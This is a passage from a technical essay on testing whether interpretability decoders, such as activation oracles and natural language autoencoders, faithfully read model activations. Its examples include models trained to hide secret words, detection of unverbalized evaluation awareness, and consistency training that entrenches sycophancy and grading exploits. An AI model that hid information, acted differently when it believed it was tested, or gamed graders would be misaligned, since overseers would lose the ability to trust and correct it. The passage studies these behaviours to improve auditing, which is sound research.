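For consistency, what matters is where the answers come from. All the answers about an activation can come from one finished text, so they will fit together if the text is coherent and the question-answering model is competent. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a source text about an awards ceremony held on March 9, 2002. Suppose the inverter writes "March 10" instead. The system will then answer as follows:

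- "Was the ceremony in March?" Yes, which is true.
- "Was it on March 9?" No, which is false.
- "Was it after March 9?" Yes, which is false.

The answers are consistent, but two of the three are wrong. The question-answering model's answers match the text it was given, which already contained the mistake.

In a system like this, the tester can find out how much of the consistency comes from sharing one text by sampling a new reconstruction for each question. If the answers now conflict about the date, the inverter's reconstructions vary on it, and reusing one text was hiding that variation. If the answers still agree, the inverter produces the date consistently, but the date may still be wrong.

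An ordinary oracle reads the activation and answers the question in a single pass. We can't see whether it forms something like a reconstruction before answering, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues separate the two steps. An oracle may interpret the text differently for each question, so if its answers agree, the tester at least learns that its interpretation is stable.

### Misreading the same way every time

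A decoder can also depend on the activation and still get the same thing wrong however we ask. The clearest examples are the blind spots for secret words that Bersia and Gaintseva found in oracles trained on models hiding "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They found these blind spots even though we might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding that word.

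Oracles trained on the same secret did much worse than the ordinary oracle, scoring 35% against 94%. When a judge also accepted related words, the scores rose to 51% and 99%, but about half of the specialized oracles' answers still had no clear connection to the right word. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

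The blind spot is in the oracle, not the model it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva trained additional models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information did reach it. But in the later layers, the word ranked progressively lower among the likely outputs than it did in the ordinary oracle.

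Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact computation responsible. One possibility is that the hidden word leaves a trace in every activation used to train the oracle, but the correct answers to the training questions don't depend on that word. The oracle could then learn to ignore the trace.

Whatever its cause, this kind of error can be very consistent. Suppose the "leaf" oracle confidently decodes the word as "river". It could answer "river" to every rewording, "no" when asked whether the word is "leaf", and "yes" when asked whether the word names a body of water. If it gave "river" on most repeated samples, the answer would also pass a consensus filter. Asking more questions wouldn't expose the error, because every answer would depend on the same faulty readout.

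Comparing two oracles trained on different data would be more useful, because they are less likely to share a blind spot. On the "leaf" model, the ordinary oracle would usually answer "leaf" and the specialized one usually wouldn't, so the tester would know that one of them was wrong. Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend, for practical use, training a varied set of reporters and treating an action as suspect if even one reports tampering. A majority vote would be risky, since four oracles with the same blind spot would outvote the one that could decode the word.

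The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, so we don't know how common such blind spots are. But they arose from ordinary oracle training on a model with a secret, the kind of model an auditor would most want to read.

### A different kind of self-agreement

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have a built-in test of how well the activation rebuilt from a description matches the original. Researchers have studied this test more than consistency across questions, and have found that false descriptions can score high on it.

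In the most extreme example, researchers working with Qwen2.5-7B changed how an NLA starts its training. Normally, Claude reads passages of text and guesses what a model would be thinking about, and the NLA first learns to imitate these guesses. The researchers instead asked Claude for guesses that were related to the passage but false. For a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

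An NLA trained on these guesses began with much worse reconstructions than a normal one, at 0.33 against 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the end of training, the gap had almost vanished:

| NLA's first training data | Reconstruction score | Share of claims true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Claude's false guesses | 0.68 | 0.7% |

For the second NLA, 99.3% of claims about the source text were false. The normal NLA made about ten times as many true claims but scored only slightly higher. Both were poor, and the normal NLA had become less truthful during the training phase that rewards reconstruction, with its share of true claims falling from 21% to 7.6%. The experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents.

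A few true details may account for most of the reconstruction. Claude almost always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when it made up everything else, and the NLAs learned to do the same. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the passage reached 0.67. The false claims may also help if they vary consistently with the subject. If passages about exercise reliably produce false claims about exercise books, the reconstructor can learn that those claims indicate a passage about exercise.

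Dingeto used the claim-flipping test to measure how much individual claims matter. If $\tilde{r}(z)$ is the reconstruction score of the original description and $\tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$ is the score after flipping claim $c$, then the claim's contribution is

$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if this drop exceeds a threshold. Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose descriptions had an average score of 0.84. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

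These figures are lower bounds, because in a control the audit detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7% or 8%, though specific claims may well be harder to detect than topics. When Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, the scores held up, but masking the important words made them collapse. This suggests the reconstruction depends on the general subject rather than the specific facts.

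Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known, and found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes. In these codes, a false phrase carried real information because both models had learned what it stood for. For example, the verbalizer could always write "mirror" when the activation encodes "lamp", and the reconstructor could learn to decode "mirror" as "lamp".

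Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's outputs. In the parts of the description that contained codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect. Agreement between two models trained together was therefore poor evidence of truth, and agreement with a separately trained model was better evidence. This is also a reason to compare separately trained oracles.

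None of these experiments tests consistency across questions. The researchers didn't ask the NLAs any questions, and the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether any two claims fit together. Training also rewards an NLA directly for reconstruction, which can lead it to exploit weaknesses in that score, whereas standard oracle training doesn't reward consistency. The results are still useful as an analogy because they show that a system can be highly consistent with itself even when most of its claims are false.

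The reconstruction test is also stricter than a consistency test in one way, because it compares the description with the activation. A verbalizer whose text didn't depend on the activation would score about 0, but an oracle that didn't use the activation could still give consistent answers to all six car-wash questions.

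## Combining consistency checks with changes to the activations

A decoder can pass any consistency test with made-up answers that agree with each other, because the test never changes the activation. To address this, the tester varies the activation, asks the same related questions about each one, and arranges the answers in a grid with a row for each activation and a column for each question.

Each row contains the answers to different questions about the same activation, so they must be consistent with each other. The answers in a column are to the same question, asked about different versions of the activation. They must change when the tester changes the content the question is about, and stay the same when the tester changes something else.

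As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full grid for a decoder, but researchers have run several tests that fill in some of its columns, mostly on natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

### A worked grid

Suppose we have four activations, each recorded just before a recommendation:

| Activation | How it differs from Near | What the target is about to recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Near | The car wash is 100 meters away | Walking |
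| Far | The prompt puts the car wash five kilometers away | Driving |
| Blue | The user mentions that the car is blue | Walking |
| Steered | The text is the same, but researchers added a vector that makes the target recommend driving | Driving |

We ask four decoders "Is it true that the model will recommend walking?" and "Is it false that the model will recommend walking?" Each cell below gives the probability that the decoder answers "Yes" to the "true" question, then to the "false" one. The numbers are invented.

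| Activation | Faithful | Ignores the activation | Inverts the text | Biased but reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.27, 0.05 |
| Far | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.27 |
| Blue | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.27, 0.05 |
| Steered | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.27 |

If we tested only the rows, we would reject the biased decoder, even though it leans towards the right recommendation every time. It is the only decoder that breaks a rule, because its two probabilities add up to 0.32. The decoder that ignores the activation and the text-inverting decoder are both perfectly consistent, but the first is wrong on Far and Steered, and the second is wrong on Steered.

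To compare activations, we can take half the difference between the two margins, which cancels the pull towards "No", and see how far it moves from Near:

| Decoder | Violation in the Near row | Near to Far | Near to Steered | Near to Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ignores the activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverts the text | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased but reading | −0.68 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

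Far is enough to detect the decoder that ignores its input, but only Steered detects the decoder that inverts the text. All four decoders pass Blue, which is meant to catch a decoder that changes its answer whenever anything in the activation changes.

The faithful and text-inverting decoders are the hardest pair to separate. They agree in six of the eight cells, and the other two distinguish them only if the steering doesn't look like text. If the added vector resembles the trace that the word "driving" would leave, a text-inverting decoder may "recover" a mention of driving that was never there and answer accordingly. The two decoders would then give the same answers in all eight cells. The tester can check for this by asking the decoder to reproduce the nearby text. If it mentions driving for Steered but not for Near, the Steered row does little to separate the two decoders.

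The tester also needs to know the right answer in at least one row. A decoder that reads the activation but always swaps walking and driving would give consistent answers along every row, and its answers would change exactly when they should. Denamganaï proves a similar result for NLAs. If we relabel the words consistently in every description and have the reconstructor undo the relabeling, no reconstruction score changes, but a person who takes the descriptions at face value would read different claims.

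### The same tokens from different contexts

AObench, Bauer and colleagues' benchmark for oracles, includes a test called "Not Just Reading Tokens". The test gives the oracle activations recorded over the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. For example, the words "so the answer must be" could follow a geometry problem or a question about French history. Attention mixes earlier text into the activations, so they differ between the two contexts. An oracle that recovers only the tokens will give the same answer both times.

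Bauer and colleagues consider this one of their most promising tests, and their improved training recipe raised the score substantially. The improvement is encouraging, given that the oracle Jakkli and colleagues tested almost never changed its answer when they transplanted identical text between runs.

But passing this test doesn't rule out text inversion. The oracle may recover the earlier context from traces that attention leaves in the activations, then reason from that. The right way to check is to compare the oracle with a model trained on the full preceding text in place of activations. Bauer and colleagues did this early in their project, and the model did about as well as the oracle, though they don't treat the result as strong evidence.

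The test also gives credit for any meaningful difference between answers, so an oracle that makes up a new story each time could score well. A tester should subtract the disagreement found when sampling repeatedly on the same context, as in a paraphrase test, and add pairs of contexts that differ only in ways unrelated to the question.

### Nearly identical sources

Lek and colleagues changed the content only slightly. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different. For each of 12 datasets, they looked for pairs of sources with similar wording and wrote one question per pair whose answer differs between the two sources. This gave 658 pairs.

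A judge model then answered each question using only an NLA's description. Lek and colleagues compared the probability it gave the correct answer $y$ when it had the right description with the probability when it had the description of the other source:

$$\text{separation} = \ln \frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{other}})}$$

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores 0, because it fits both sources equally well. The average separation roughly doubled during training, so the descriptions increasingly captured details that distinguish one source from its neighbor.

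Lek and colleagues split this number into the benefit of having the right description instead of none and the harm of having the wrong one. Late in training, the benefit was 0.31 to 0.49 nats, depending on the target model, and the harm was 0.91 to 1.86. Most of this gap follows from the logarithm, not from the descriptions misleading more than they inform. With no description, the judge is at chance, or 0.5, so the benefit can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, while the harm has no upper limit. For example, if a description leads the judge to give a probability of 0.9 to the right answer for the description's own source, the other source's answer gets 0.1. The benefit is then $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, and the harm is $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$.

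The measured benefit corresponds to the right answer typically getting a probability of about 0.68 to 0.82, which is well above chance for a two-option question but far from reliable.

These pairs resemble Near and Far in the grid. The two texts differ, so an NLA that only recovers the text will pass. Because each question concerns the one detail that differs between the texts, a description can score well even if the rest of it is false. Unsupported claims did become more common over the same training.

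### A different answer isn't necessarily a true one

Denamganaï measured the gap between sensitivity and truth directly. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short account that was true according to the transcript, then changed one or two claims to make false versions that read just as well. Judge models ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. The score measures how much the evidence improved the ranking, where 0% matches the ranking with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking.

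Judges that read NLA descriptions were fairly good at picking out which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B. They were much worse at telling the true account from its rivals:

| Evidence given to the judge | Gain when separating the true account from close rivals |
|---|---|
| NLA description, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% |
| NLA description, Gemma-3-12B | About 25% |
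| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Full transcript | 92% to 100% |

These readers are therefore sensitive to the activation, since their text identifies its source, but they omit or get wrong much of the detail needed for an accurate description. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the oracle, which was given one generic request and none of the accounts. An oracle might do better if asked specifically about each disputed claim.

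Denamganaï also had judges work out whether a model that answered multiple-choice questions with a hint would have answered differently without it, which the transcript doesn't settle. The correct answer came from running the model without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's role in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. Checking only whether the descriptions change with the conversation would have missed this failure.

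### Making a situation more or less like a test

No one can directly check whether a model believes it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should raise or lower that belief in Claude Opus 4.6 and tested whether the NLA's descriptions changed as predicted. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grader found it in any of the NLA's 50 descriptions.

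In a first comparison of evaluations with real use, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

They then steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the direction raised the flagged share and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The flagged share fell or stayed level on all 11, although several changes were within noise.

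Evaluation transcripts differ from real ones in their text, and so do the realistic rewrites, so an NLA that recovers the text and infers from it whether it looks like a test would pass both checks. Steering is a better control because the prompt stays the same, but the NLA could be detecting the vector that the researchers added. Steering away from the direction is more informative because the results suggest that the unsteered activations already contained something that the steering removed.

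Šekrst and Geld accept that these manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. The manipulations still don't show what that state represents. It could represent "this looks like an exam question" or "someone is testing me", and either can be true without the other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a flagged share of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is 20% likely to be in a test. They also warn that their rule, which flags a transcript if any of 50 token descriptions triggers the grader, is arbitrary. A small change in the grader could nearly double the share without any change in the model. If each description had an independent 0.45% chance of triggering the grader, 20% of transcripts would be flagged, and at 1% per description, the share would be 39%.

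Readings can also shift in the right direction on average and still be unreliable for a single transcript. Suppose a manipulation shifts a decoder's margin by half a standard deviation. With 50 transcripts in each condition, the shift would be 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would report as a clear effect. But if we picked one transcript from each condition, the decoder would rank them correctly only 64% of the time.

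The section-sign model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* makes it possible to check individual prompts, using the sign as a label. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the share of replies to HarmBench's harmful requests that contained the sign rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. Yet the oracle predicted the sign poorly, with a best median AUC of 0.632. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and the best version of the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into likely words using an average of the later layers, reached 0.717. Since all three methods struggled, the poor predictions may be partly due to what the activations contain before the model writes the sign, and not only to the oracle.

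### Editing a description and steering with the difference

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from text to activation. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model normally rhymes with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the next line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave a steering direction:

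$$\Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the line break and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

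A vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the model's apparent view of a reward and leaving its choice of number to follow from that. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector of the same kind. However, the original behavior was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

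These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in the target that has the expected effect. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, because the direction $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts. Steering towards "mouse" might work even if the model had never planned "rabbit". A useful control would start from a description with an invented plan, such as "giraffe", and edit that to "mouse". If this steered the model equally well, successful steering would be little evidence that the unedited description was true.

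For a grid, steering is most useful for creating activations with known content. Bazzani and Mossing injected concepts into Qwen3-8B at layer 12 and checked whether NLA descriptions of the resulting activations named them. They dropped "xylophones" because that vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. This was sensible, since we can't count missing a change as a decoder error if the change doesn't affect the target's behavior. Their baseline NLA named injected concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

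### Training a decoder to be consistent

Developers could also train decoders to give consistent answers, or keep the most consistent of several versions. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a decoder trained for consistency across paraphrases or negations. The closest work is on a model that answers questions about medical images.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Before training, rewording changed the model's answer on 14.6% of questions. They first trained the model with a penalty for giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

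They then added a penalty for wrong answers. The share of changed answers fell to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference within noise. On X-rays from a different dataset, the share fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%.

A negation penalty would stop a decoder from always answering "Yes", but not from always predicting walking or giving 0.5 to every question. Adding labels would prevent those shortcuts. But if the labels come from text, as in standard oracle training, they would still reward a decoder that reconstructs the text from the activations.

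Training decoders for consistency also makes consistency weaker evidence of faithfulness. Suppose that 90% of faithful decoders and 30% of unfaithful ones pass a consistency test. Passing then triples the odds that a decoder is faithful. If training raises these rates to 98% and 95%, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.03, which makes the test almost useless.

Selection has a milder effect because it doesn't change any decoder. If 10 of 100 versions are faithful, 9 of those and 27 of the unfaithful ones would pass the original test. Choosing at random among those that pass raises the chance of getting a faithful decoder from 10% to 25%. Reporting the chosen version's consistency as further evidence would be a mistake, because the 25% already accounts for it.

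Rewarding agreement can also entrench errors. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 ordinary language models that had deliberately been given faults. Training usually reduced unstable faults, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Sycophancy, which was stable, more often got worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method.

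They also prove that generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one helps if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be faulty. If they are more likely to be faulty, this selection makes faults more common, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. Training a decoder on the most common answer should therefore help where agreement is correlated with accuracy, as it was for the secret words, and do harm where the decoder has a blind spot like those that Bersia and Gaintseva found.

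### Holding out questions, and rewarding change

A developer can preserve some of the evidence by training on some relations between questions and testing on others, for example training on paraphrases and negations, then testing on entailment and mutually exclusive options. This would catch a decoder that had only learned to reverse its answer whenever a question contains "false".

The held-out test wouldn't catch a decoder that had learned to settle on one story and answer every question from it, because that skill carries over to every logical relation. A decoder could therefore pass the test without drawing its answers from the activation, though failing it would show that the training was narrow.

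How far such training carries over is uncertain. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained language models to write reasoning from which an observer could predict their answers to altered questions. This worked well when the alterations were planted cues or came from a model, and less well for generic alterations and for cues that argued against an answer. These were ordinary models explaining their own answers, so the result is only weak evidence about decoders.

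Developers can also use the columns of the grid in training. Bauer and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning. A judge model rewarded an oracle if its answer changed when they swapped in activations from a meaningfully different context. It also rewarded answers for being specific, adding insight, not being obviously wrong and following instructions. Some of their evaluation scores rose and others fell, and they aren't confident that the resulting oracle is more useful. Because they combined five criteria, we can't tell what the swap test contributed. They think the main obstacle is getting a judge to tell good oracle answers from bad ones. In a separate attempt, they trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and the oracle often ended up producing repetitive outputs.

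Bazzani and Mossing found a similar trade-off. A short training phase that rewarded true claims made NLA descriptions more accurate but less likely to name an injected concept, plausibly because their judge checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. An injected concept appears in neither, so the reward may have trained the NLA to favor content that the text supports, even when the activation contains something else.

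A decoder rewarded only for changing its answer can earn the reward by changing it every time. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a paper on recognizing emotions from faces, suggests a remedy. One term in its training objective requires the prediction to change in the right direction when the researchers remove a relevant facial movement, and another penalizes any change in the prediction when they remove an irrelevant one. For decoders, these terms would correspond to Far and Blue.

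Neither term addresses text inversion, which requires examples like Steered, where the target's state changes but the text doesn't. Researchers can label such examples by experimenting on the target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict whether replacing part of another model's internal state would change its output, for example when part of the state for "Paris is the capital of" is replaced with part of the state for "Rome is the capital of". Half the replacements changed the output, so a model couldn't do well by always predicting a change. The trained models did better than untrained ones, which mostly guessed, and Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting effects on itself. A developer using such experiments would need to keep some kinds of intervention out of training, for the same reason as with the questions.
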